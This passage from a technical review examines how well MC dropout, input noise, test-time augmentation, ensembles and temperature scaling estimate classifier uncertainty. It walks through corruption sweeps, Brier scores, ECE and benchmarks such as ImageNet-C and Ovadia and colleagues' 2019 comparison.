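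A simpler explanation for all four classifiers is that they had never trained on such alterations, and at this resolution even a small rotation or crop changes many pixels. Batch normalisation probably made the problem worse in the convolutional networks. Changing only brightness, contrast and blur did less harm than moving the pixels. With 25 copies, ResNet-18 scored 90.1% on blood cells with those changes alone, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both.

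The number of copies was not the cause either. The paper's curves show the largest loss with a single altered copy and a partial recovery as the number grows, which contradicts a statement in its text that more copies make the damage worse. Averaging removes the differences between copies but not an error that they share. With one altered copy, including the original image reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 points to 2.6. With 10 or more copies, most of that benefit was gone because the altered ones dominated the average.

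Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others. ResNet-18's ECE on skin lesions fell from 0.196 to 0.039, but the small convolutional network's ECE on blood cells rose from 0.011 to 0.136. Averaging usually lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident classifier and harms one that was already well calibrated.

Altering the input can't reduce accuracy if the user takes the predicted class from a single pass on the original image and uses the altered copies only to estimate uncertainty. The spread of predictions across the copies may still be misleading if the network classifies altered images poorly. Testing the classifier on held-out images, with one alteration applied at a time, shows which alterations it can handle.

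### Disturbances added only at inference

Mi and colleagues used this arrangement to compare Gaussian noise, dropout, and flips and rotations of the input on networks that others had already trained. They applied the noise and the dropout to one layer at a time, mostly inside the network, so their noise results are only partly about input noise. They kept the original network's single-pass output as the prediction.

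These were regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number for each pixel. One was super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp picture from a coarse one, and the other was estimating the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. The table shows the correlation between variance and absolute error, computed separately over pixels and over whole images, for the best settings Mi and colleagues found.

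| Source of the variance | Sharpening, pixels | Sharpening, images | Distance, pixels | Distance, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | 0.394 | 0.930 | 0.208 | 0.596 |
| Dropout at inference only | 0.376 | 0.882 | 0.284 | 0.677 |
| Gaussian noise at inference only | 0.288 | 0.780 | 0.288 | 0.708 |
| MC dropout | 0.390 | 0.943 | 0.134 | 0.471 |

No method was best on both tasks. Gaussian noise had the lowest correlations in sharpening and the highest in estimating distance. Flips and rotations were at a disadvantage in the distance task because Mi and colleagues used only one horizontal flip, since turning a room on its side would disrupt the network's predictions. MC dropout was also at a disadvantage there because the original network had only one dropout layer, near its end. Mi and colleagues expect that MC dropout would have matched dropout added at inference if the network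 had been trained with dropout in its middle layers.

The result for noise in sharpening also depended heavily on the network. For a second network, trained with a different loss, the correlation over images was only 0.055 for noise, compared with 0.404 for dropout added at inference. The correlations over images are imprecise because the sharpening test set has 14 images.

These results don't establish how well input noise works for classifiers. Mi and colleagues' only classification experiments compare MC dropout with the entropy of an ordinary single pass, without testing noise or transformations. On CIFAR-100, single-pass entropy had a correlation of 0.669 with the loss, compared with 0.537 for MC dropout with eight passes. This is another reason to compare any repeated-pass method with the plain softmax output.

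In *GATTA*, Bánfi, Gézsi and Formanek (2026) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. They used uncertainty over altered graphs to choose which nodes to label next, and measured how much accuracy improved. Gaussian noise on the node features gave an average gain of 0.69 ± 0.67 percentage points, while masking features, which amounts to dropout on the inputs, gave 0.03 ± 0.83. They conclude that noise is better because masking destroys information, but the ranges overlap widely, and there is no common scale for matching a masking rate to a noise variance. The difference is a reason to try noise first on such data, but it is not direct evidence about calibration.

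Their comparison of ways to combine the passes is more informative. Averaging the probabilities over the altered graphs, then computing an uncertainty score, gave almost no gain (0.12 ± 1.04 points). Computing the score on each altered graph and averaging the scores gave a gain of 2.49 ± 1.42 points. When the score is entropy, the difference between these two scores is the mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, so here including that disagreement made the choice of nodes worse. Discarding the altered graphs on which a node's predicted class changed raised the gain from averaged probabilities to 1.96 ± 1.27 points. Bánfi and colleagues' explanation is that some alterations had removed the evidence for the label, so the disagreement reflected damage to the input more than doubt about the original node.

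## Running a corruption sweep and reading the softmax confidence

A corruption sweep shows whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy as its inputs get worse. The tester corrupts the same test inputs in one way, a little more at each step, and records accuracy and confidence each time. Gal and Ghahramani ran a small version on a single handwritten digit and looked at how much the outputs varied from one forward pass to the next.

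### One rotated digit

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tests the MNIST classifier mentioned earlier, an early convolutional network called LeNet, on 12 images made by rotating one image of the digit 1 step by step. It runs 100 stochastic passes on each image and shows every pass as a point, with separate plots for the logits and softmax outputs of the three digits with the highest values.

The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the first image, the logits for class 1 were far above those for the other classes, so the prediction was confident. On the middle images, the logits of different classes overlapped, and the softmax outputs spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Even moderate variation in the logits can cause this spread. If the difference between two classes' logits varies from −4 to 4 across the passes, the probability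 of the first class varies from 0.02 to 0.98.

Gal and Ghahramani conclude that a classifier should not simply return "5" for the middle image, and that one would expect it to ask a person for the label. They suggest measuring the scatter with predictive entropy or the variation ratio. *Uncertainty Quality*, which recounts the experiment, argues specifically against choosing the class with the highest output in such a case.

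The experiment illustrates how forward passes can disagree where a single output might look confident. But one digit can't show whether the confidence matched the network's accuracy, which has to be measured over many images. The last five images are more worrying than the middle ones because the network gave the same wrong answer for all of them, and passes that agree on a wrong answer give no warning.

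### Setting up the sweep

A full sweep replaces the single digit with a labelled test set.

1. Train the network, choose the dropout rate, noise level, temperature and number of passes on held-out data, and then change none of them.
2. Choose one kind of corruption and several levels of it, including zero, and apply each level to the whole test set.
3. Keep every image's original label.
4. Run all the methods on the same damaged images, including one ordinary pass without any disturbance.
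5. At each level, record accuracy, mean softmax confidence, mean predictive entropy and a score that depends on both the probabilities and the labels, such as the Brier score.

The program should draw the corruption once per image and use the same damaged image for all T passes. Drawing new corruption on every pass would add input noise to whatever disturbance the method already uses, and the spread across passes would reflect both. For pixel corruption, it also helps to fix a random pixel order for each image and damage the first 20%, then the first 40%, and so on. Each level then contains all the damage of the level before, which makes the curves smoother.

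The corruption levels should run from barely visible damage to damage that hides the object completely. Some corruptions change the correct label, as when rotation turns a 6 into a 9, and keeping the original label is then a mistake. Once no trace of the object remains, the label no longer describes the image, but that level is still useful because the correct confidence is known. With ten equally common classes, the confidence should be 10% for each class, and the predictive entropy should be log 10, or 2.30 nats.

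With N test images and accuracy a, the standard error of the accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/N). At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.6 for 1,000. This error covers only the variation from sampling the test images. Retraining would give a different network and a different curve, so a careful sweep also repeats the training. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, swept rotations and sideways shifts of MNIST digits and plotted the standard error over ten runs.

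They also say that, ideally, entropy should rise as the damage grows and accuracy falls, while calibration should stay as good as it was on clean data. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't count against an uncertainty estimate, but the estimate fails if confidence doesn't fall with it.

Some noise experiments with a similar design test how well a method learns from bad data, not whether a properly trained classifier becomes less confident when its input is damaged. In *Comparison of Bayesian Neural Network Methods under Noisy Conditions*, Pikše and Urtans (2025) altered between 0% and 50% of the training records in a table of 8,124 mushrooms, changing both the features and the labels "edible" and "poisonous". They then compared the methods' accuracy and its standard deviation. The standard deviation of accuracy doesn't show whether confidence drops either, because 100 dropout passes can disagree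 about many records and still make about the same number of mistakes each.

### The Brier score and its parts

Accuracy ignores the stated probabilities, while mean confidence and entropy ignore the labels. A proper scoring rule uses both, and its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule based on squared errors:

B = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c (pₙ(c) − yₙ(c))²

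Here pₙ(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the nth image, and yₙ(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A perfect classifier scores 0, one that is always certain of a wrong class scores 2, and one that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 scores 0.9. Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, so their scores for ten classes are a tenth as large.

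The score splits into three terms:

B = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is in the test set. Resolution measures how well the predictions sort the images into groups with different outcomes, and higher is better. Reliability measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name.

The 100 predictions from the earlier ECE example can serve as a small worked case if we score only whether the top class was right and assign each prediction its bin's average confidence. Overall accuracy was 0.76.

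| Share of predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Reliability term | Resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 × 0.05² = 0.0013 | 0.50 × 0.14² = 0.0098 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.15² = 0.0068 | 0.30 × 0.16² = 0.0077 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.20 × 0.10² = 0.0020 | 0.20 × 0.11² = 0.0024 |

Uncertainty is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, resolution is 0.0199 and reliability is 0.0100, so the score is 0.1725. Correcting each bin's confidence to match its accuracy would remove the reliability term, lowering the score to 0.1625. A classifier that assigned a confidence of 0.76 to every prediction would also have a reliability term and ECE of zero, but its resolution would be zero too, so its score would be 0.1824.

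In a sweep that scores all the classes, the labels don't change, so the uncertainty term stays constant, at 0.9 for ten equally common classes. As the damage removes information from the images, resolution shrinks towards zero and the score of a well-calibrated classifier rises to at most 0.9. A score above 0.9 means the classifier would have scored better by giving every class the same probability.

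The main alternative to the Brier score is the negative log-likelihood, which is also a proper scoring rule. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises that loss from 4.6 to 9.2 but changes the Brier score by only about 0.02. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the log-likelihood can give too much weight to very small probabilities, and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Recording both scores requires no extra forward passes.

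### Ready-made corruption sets

Results are hard to compare when researchers add different kinds of noise to photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore published ImageNet-C, which contains copies of the ImageNet validation photographs damaged by 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each.

| Group | Corruptions |
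|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Smaller versions of ImageNet-C include CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the images with Gaussian noise have slight compression artifacts. Researchers who generate the noise themselves get slightly different inputs and should say so when comparing their results with published ones.

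Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. They supply four others for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation. A user could pick a dropout rate with these four and keep the other 15 for the final sweep.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a network's errors on corrupted images with those of AlexNet, an older network. For each kind of corruption, it divides the sum of the network's error rates over the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. A second version, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, largely because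 it made fewer on clean ones, but corruption increased its error slightly more.

Neither number depends on confidence. Two networks with the same mCE may assign very different confidence to their mistakes, so a test of uncertainty can use the images from ImageNet-C but needs its own measures. Ovadia and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels.

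A companion set, ImageNet-P, consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly between frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. They leave out the class probabilities because networks differ in calibration. When the scale of the image changed gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. This flip rate resembles the disagreement between noisy passes, and it needs no labels.

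These sets omit some common kinds of damage. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation, and introduces a broader set for that reason. ImageNet-C would therefore not cover Gal and Ghahramani's rotated digit. ImageNet-P includes translation and rotation, but only in small steps. For a classifier with a known use, it makes sense to add the kinds of damage that its own camera or sensor produces.

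### A sweep over noisy digits

*Dropout as A Variational Approximation to Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Cambridge student poster by Burt, Ísaksson and colleagues, repeats and extends Gal and Ghahramani's work on MNIST. It compares standard dropout with MC dropout on images with between 0% and 100% of their pixels corrupted, and the sweep is small enough to check by hand. The gap in the table below is confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

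| Corrupted pixels | Standard: confidence | Standard: accuracy | Standard: gap | MC: confidence | MC: accuracy | MC: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.58% | 96.29% | +0.3 | 95.91% | 97.62% | −1.7 |
| 20% | 91.12% | 93.21% | −2.1 | 88.80% | 94.07% | −5.3 |
| 40% | 77.86% | 77.72% | +0.1 | 72.99% | 77.55% | −4.6 |
| 60% | 67.43% | 40.95% | +26.5 | 59.12% | 43.95% | +15.2 |
| 80% | 68.33% | 17.32% | +51.0 | 56.80% | 18.53% | +38.3 |
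| 100% | 63.44% | 9.55% | +53.9 | 55.20% | 9.68% | +45.5 |

Up to 40% corruption, MC dropout was underconfident, and its average confidence was further from its accuracy than standard dropout's was. From 60% on, both methods were badly overconfident, though MC dropout was less so. When every pixel was corrupted, accuracy was at chance, but MC dropout's average confidence was still 55.2%, which was 45.5 points above its accuracy. For standard dropout, the gap was 53.9 points.

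MC dropout has an advantage under heavy corruption because its confidence was already 8 points lower than standard dropout's at 60% corruption. Between 60% and 100% corruption, confidence fell by 3.9 points with MC dropout and 4.0 with standard dropout, while accuracy fell by more than 30 points with both. Standard dropout became slightly more confident between 60% and 80% corruption, as its accuracy fell from 41% to 17%.

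A rough Brier score measures the failure at 100% corruption. If every prediction had the average confidence and split the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, standard dropout would score about 1.22 and MC dropout about 1.13. Giving every class a probability of 0.1 would score 0.90, so MC dropout removed somewhat more than a quarter of standard dropout's excess over that baseline.

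In the poster's table, MC dropout has lower confidence at every noise level, which matches the caption. The caption's other claim, that MC dropout is more accurate on noisy data, is wrong at 40% noise, where it was 0.17 percentage points less accurate. That is a difference of only 17 images if the test used all 10,000 MNIST test digits.

Burt and colleagues give no error bars for this table, although they show standard deviations over ten trials in a separate figure. They also don't state how they corrupted the pixels or how many passes they averaged. With 10,000 images, the sampling error of each accuracy would be at most half a point, so random selection of images can't explain gaps of 15 to 54 points. But a second training run might reverse differences of a point or so between the two methods. The network was also relatively weak, misclassifying 3.7% of clean digits, compared with 0.76%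 for the network that McClure and Kriegeskorte trained without noise.

The small gaps in the table, such as standard dropout's 0.1 at 40% corruption, don't establish good calibration either, because each is in effect a single-bin ECE, in which overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out.

### Why confidence stops falling

With ten classes, softmax confidence is 10% only if all ten logits are equal. Ordinary training doesn't push the logits towards equality, because every training image belongs to one of the classes and the loss falls as the gap in favour of that class grows. Noise will generally produce some gap too, and even a moderate gap raises confidence well above 10%. If one logit exceeds nine equal ones by 2.75, confidence is 63%, about what standard dropout gave to fully corrupted digits. The average confidence on clean digits corresponds to a gap of about 5.5, so corruption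 could halve the gap and still leave confidence above 60%.

The theorem by Hein and colleagues, described earlier, rules out a general tendency for confidence to fall with distance from the data. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds less as the input moves away from a stored training example. All the logits then approach zero, and the probabilities become nearly equal.

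Hein and colleagues tested whether the limited range of pixel values protects real networks from overconfidence. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixels back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had confidence above 95%. Many valid images that contain no object therefore get very high confidence, but the researchers found these by deliberately scaling the noise to raise confidence.

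The level at which confidence settles under ordinary noise has to be measured. Hein and colleagues built noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. An ordinary network's average confidence on these images was 0.463 for MNIST, 0.614 for CIFAR-100, 0.720 for street-view house numbers (SVHN) and 0.825 for CIFAR-10. The 63% in the Cambridge table is within this range. By 60% corruption, what remained of the digit probably had little effect on the confidence, which was mostly the network's response to the noise.

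MC dropout lowers the plateau only to the extent that predictions differ between passes. An average confidence of 55.2% means that, for a typical fully corrupted image, the averaged prediction puts more than half of its probability on one class. Confidence would fall to 10% only if the averaged probabilities were about equal across all ten classes. The masks remove different units on each pass, but the remaining units use the same learned weights, so a noise pattern that happens to raise the probability of one class tends to raise it on many passes.

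Temperature scaling lowers the plateau, but it also lowers confidence on clean digits, where high confidence is justified. In the simplified calculation with nine equal logits, a temperature of 3.4 would reduce standard dropout's confidence to 20% on fully corrupted digits and 36% on clean digits, although the network classifies 96% of the clean digits correctly.

### Common misreadings

Confidence curves should always appear next to accuracy curves, with the gap between them or a proper score at each level, because a falling confidence curve can easily look good when it isn't. In the Cambridge sweep, MC dropout's confidence fell by 41 points from clean to fully corrupted digits, and standard dropout's fell by 33. At the first three levels, MC dropout's confidence was further from its accuracy than standard dropout's was, although the confidence curves alone make MC dropout look better throughout.

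Even the gap doesn't show how confidence is distributed across images. A classifier can average 0.55 by giving every image 0.55, or by giving half of them 1.0 and the other half 0.1. A system that accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.9 would accept none in the first case and half in the second. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also plot, for each confidence threshold, the number of predictions above it and their accuracy.

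Testing with the noise used in training can make a classifier look much more cautious than it is. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks in which half of every batch was noise images, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on new noise images of the same kind fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value, and the test error stayed at 8.87%. A sweep that ended in such noise would miss the high confidence that remained on other images. Confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 hardly moved, from 0.764 to 0.761, though on house numbers it fell from 0.800 to 0.327. Hein and colleagues also searched near the noise images for ones that raised the confidence, and on those it averaged 0.985.

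Hendrycks and Dietterich rule out training on the test corruptions, partly because in earlier experiments training on one kind of blur didn't help enough with other kinds. The rule also matters for repeated noisy passes. In McClure and Kriegeskorte's sweep, for example, the test corruption was Gaussian pixel noise, and some of the networks had been trained with random weights in the layer that receives the pixels.

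Using the same kind of noise for sampling and corruption is also a problem, because the two combine. If the corruption has standard deviation s and each pass adds independent noise of standard deviation σ, the total noise in the network's input has standard deviation √(s² + σ²), ignoring clipping. With σ = 0.1, the network never receives a clean image, even at level zero. At s = 0.5, the total is 0.51, so the sampling noise hardly changes the overall noise level. The user may conclude that the method works best on lightly damaged images when the result only reflects the ratio of the two noise levels. A sweep over blur or fog is a fairer test of Gaussian input noise.

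Averaging over different corruptions can hide large errors in opposite directions. If a classifier is 20 points overconfident under noise and 20 points underconfident in fog, its average gap is zero. Averaging over levels can also hide differences. Over the six levels of the Cambridge table, the average gap is 21.6 points for standard dropout and 14.6 for MC dropout, even though MC dropout did worse over part of the range. An average also matches actual use only if every corruption in it is equally common there. ResNet-50's errors relative to AlexNet ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and a user with an outdoor camera may care about one of these much more than the other. Ovadia and colleagues show the variation at each level by giving the quartiles and extremes over the corruption types.

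MNIST alone is a poor guide to other images. Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network separated digits from noise almost perfectly by confidence, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.998, but their CIFAR-10 network reached only 0.827. The MNIST network also handled noise better than it handled EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in much the same style as the digits. Its average confidence was 0.463 on noise and 0.821 on EMNIST. A sweep that adds noise to MNIST digits therefore tests a kind of damage that softmax confidence detects unusually well on MNIST, and the Cambridge gaps of about 50 points arose under these favourable conditions.

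## How the methods compare across datasets and corruptions

Tests on digits with varying amounts of noise do not show whether dropout or weight noise also helps on harder data or against other kinds of corruption. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019, and it set the pattern for later tests. They compared seven methods: an ordinary network with one pass, the same network after temperature scaling, MC dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, learned weight noise trained with flipout, and versions of dropout and learned weight noise restricted to the last layer. They did not test input noise.

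For photographs, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five severity levels each, producing 80 corrupted copies of each test set. MC dropout dropped units before every convolutional and fully connected layer, but not input pixels. Methods that need random forward passes averaged 128 per image. They chose the dropout rate and training settings by log-likelihood on clean held-out data, except on ImageNet, where they did no tuning.

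The table shows results over the 80 corrupted copies. A quarter of the copies had an ECE above the 75th percentile. The Brier scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. (The paper's formula divides the score by the number of classes, but a ten-class score could then never exceed 0.2, so the published values must be undivided.)

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: 75th percentile ECE | CIFAR-10: median Brier | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: median Brier |
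|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| Learned weight noise | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer weight noise | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.766 |

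On CIFAR-10, MC dropout reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.034, about as much as the ensemble did, but the ensemble was clearly better on the copies hardest to calibrate. At the 75th percentile, MC dropout's ECE was 0.174, hardly better than the 0.180 from temperature scaling, which needs only one pass. Dropout's Brier score there was still better (0.633 against 0.670).

Last-layer dropout is used to save computation, but its ECE was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Its passes all start from the same features, so if the corruption has already distorted those features, the passes may well predict the same wrong class.

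The benchmark doesn't include a network trained with dropout but run without it at test time. The MC dropout network differs from the ordinary one both in training and at test time, so some of its advantage may come from training with dropout and not from averaging the passes. The comparison for learned weight noise is also affected by other changes to the network. To get it to train on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used flipout in only one layer of each block, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and carefully tuned the starting weights.

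One experiment tested whether ensembles do better only because they contain more weights. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or heavy corruption.

### A lower ECE with a worse Brier score

On ImageNet, MC dropout had a much lower median ECE than the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102) but a worse Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). The two metrics can disagree because ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, while the Brier score also gets worse when predictions are less informative about the correct class.

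Suppose two classifiers label the same images from 1,000 classes. The first is right on 60% of them and always has a confidence of 0.70. The second is right on 50% and always has a confidence of 0.52. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.02, so the second is better calibrated. If each spreads its remaining probability thinly over the other classes, a correct prediction with confidence p has a Brier score of about (1 − p)² and a wrong one has a score of about 1 + p². The first classifier averages 0.65 and the second 0.75, so the first has the better Brier score.

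Dropout's predictions also seem to have been less informative than the ordinary network's. If every ImageNet prediction were off by the median gap, the squared gap would be about 0.010 for the ordinary network and 0.002 for dropout, so better calibration would improve dropout's Brier score by roughly 0.01. The score was instead 0.021 worse, so dropout probably lost about 0.03 in resolution, the part of the score that improves when predictions separate images with different outcomes. The estimate is rough because the medians may come from different corruptions and the full score covers all 1,000 classes. A likely cause of the loss is lower accuracy from using dropout in every layer at a rate that nobody had tuned for ImageNet.

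The ImageNet results also contradict two of the paper's general statements. Dropout had a worse Brier score than temperature scaling, although Ovadia and colleagues write that it consistently did better. Last-layer dropout did better than the ordinary network in both columns of the table, contrary to their statement that it did worse on shifted data.

### The ranking changes with the data

Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, averaging 300 passes per image for learned weight noise. As the distortion grew, the methods had similar accuracy, but their Brier scores diverged. Learned weight noise had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under heavy distortion. Its predictions were less confident in general, and the confident ones were more often right. This fits McClure and Kriegeskorte's finding that noise on weights held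 up better than noise on units as images got noisier. But the ensemble came first on both sets of photographs, and Ovadia's team warns that the order on MNIST doesn't predict the order elsewhere.

Learned weight noise was also the hardest method to get working on larger problems. The team found it difficult to train on ImageNet and on text, and it failed on 37 million advertising records from the company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. Its Brier score was 0.512 and its ECE 0.254, regardless of how much the data was corrupted. A network that gave "no click" a probability near 1 for every record would score about the same, since about a quarter of the records are clicks.

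In the advertising test, Ovadia and colleagues simulated change over time by replacing each categorical feature, such as a product code, with a random value at a set probability. The ensemble had the best Brier score until this probability passed 60%, when MC dropout overtook it. The ensemble's resolution fell fastest, while dropout lost both resolution and calibration more slowly.

Dropout's win on the advertising data has little practical value because, under heavy corruption, both dropout and the ensemble did worse than a constant guess. Giving every record a 25% chance of a click would score about 0.38, while at the 75th percentile dropout scored 0.393 and the ensemble 0.395. Temperature scaling worsened calibration on these data, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

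For text, the team trained a small recurrent network, which reads words in order, to sort messages from ten online discussion groups. They tested it on messages from ten other groups and on unrelated sentences. None of these test texts has a correct label, so a good method should give low confidence. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the messages from other groups. MC dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than the ordinary network did, although it averaged only five passes. Last-layer dropout produced more confident mistakes than the ordinary network.

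A test on bacterial DNA gave a similar ranking of the methods. The classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the test set also contained sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, and MC dropout beat temperature scaling. But even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Finding the mistakes among clean photographs

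A system that rejects doubtful inputs should assign lower confidence to its mistakes than to its correct predictions. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested this for 523 pretrained classifiers on clean ImageNet photographs, using the area under the ROC curve to measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

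MC dropout with 30 passes was tested on 11 of these classifiers, all from the VGG and MobileNet families. Its ranking was worse than that of the plain softmax confidence on every one.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence, one pass | MC dropout, entropy of 30 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 86.88% | 86.14% |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 86.20% | 84.54% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.05% | 84.68% |
| VGG16 | 86.76% | 85.02% |
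| VGG11 without batch normalisation | 86.19% | 83.94% |

The declines ranged from 0.74 to 2.25 percentage points, while accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points. Galil and colleagues note that Geifman and El-Yaniv saw the same weakness in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Mi and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100, where the entropy of a single ordinary pass tracked the loss better than MC dropout did.

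However, the experiment changed the score as well as turning on dropout, using softmax confidence for the ordinary pass and predictive entropy for the dropout passes. Entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other 999 classes, so the change of score may explain some of the loss. Scoring the averaged dropout prediction by its softmax confidence would have shown whether it does. The standard versions of these networks also have dropout only near the end, the placement that did badly on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 benchmark. The result is good evidence against turning on dropout in a downloaded VGG or MobileNet to find its errors, but weaker evidence about networks with dropout throughout.

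Results depended heavily on the network. One vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident. A large EfficientNet could not reach 95% at any confidence threshold. Of the training methods Galil and colleagues compared, distillation, which trains a network to copy another network's outputs, most improved the ranking of predictions by confidence.

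Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking too. It divides all logits by one constant, which can change which of two images has the higher confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose image A has one serious rival class, with a logit 1 below the top one, and image B has 100 weak rivals, each 5 below. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.60. At a temperature of 0.5 the gaps double, and the confidences become 0.88 and 0.995, so B now ranks above A.

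### Why calibration and ranking can disagree

Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero, but an investor can't use its confidence to pick out its mistakes. Model B has an ECE of 0.40, yet an investor who ignores its predictions with confidence below 0.5 will never act on a wrong one.

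MC dropout can improve calibration on damaged images simply by lowering confidence on all of them. If a network classifies 40% of a set of blurred photographs correctly with an average confidence of 0.70, subtracting 0.25 from every confidence score would shrink the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 0.30 to 0.05. The images would keep the same confidence ranking, so a system that rejects the least certain fifth would still reject the same ones.

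Ranking images by uncertainty requires information that differs from image to image, and dropout can reduce that information. Each pass uses a thinned network, which may lose a feature that the full network needed to recognise the object. On clean photographs, where the full network usually works well, the resulting disagreement between passes may depend more on the missing units than on the image. On damaged or unfamiliar inputs, disagreement can add information that a single pass lacks. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found that, for ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, discarding the images with the most disagreement improved results substantially more than discarding those with the lowest confidence.

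The baselines also differ. The 2019 benchmark compared a network trained with dropout against one trained without it, whereas the ImageNet study ran the same trained network in two ways. A benefit from training with dropout would therefore appear only in the first comparison.

Across all 523 classifiers, better ranking of errors was only loosely associated with better calibration (the rank correlation between the area under the curve and expected calibration error, or ECE, was −0.44). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 networks from the XCiT family, so the XCiT networks that ranked errors better tended to be worse calibrated.

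### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests mostly show the same split between finding errors and recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on synthetic driving scenes, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car and so on. The table gives averages over three training runs. The third column is the error rate among accepted pixels, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. The last column is the area under the ROC curve for recognising unfamiliar objects.

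| Method | Pixel accuracy | ECE | Error among accepted pixels | Recognising unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.59% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 81.34% |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 92.62% | 1.52% | 1.01% | 83.16% |
| Deep ensemble of four | 94.29% | 1.58% | 0.63% | 84.03% |

MC dropout was worse than the ordinary network at everything except recognising unfamiliar objects. Galil and colleagues report that MC dropout also did well in a companion study on photographs of objects outside the known classes. The ensemble was better than dropout on every measure except ECE, where both did worse than the ordinary network. Lafage's team attributes the ensemble's poor calibration to randomly altering the images during training.

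The same paper compares dropout with learned weight noise on eight uncorrupted time-series datasets. Each method had a lower ECE than the ordinary network on four of the eight. Dropout had a lower ECE than weight noise on five datasets and a higher one on three, which is no basis for preferring either. The table also lists an accuracy of 100% for dropout on a dataset where every other method scored below 79%, which is almost certainly a mistake.

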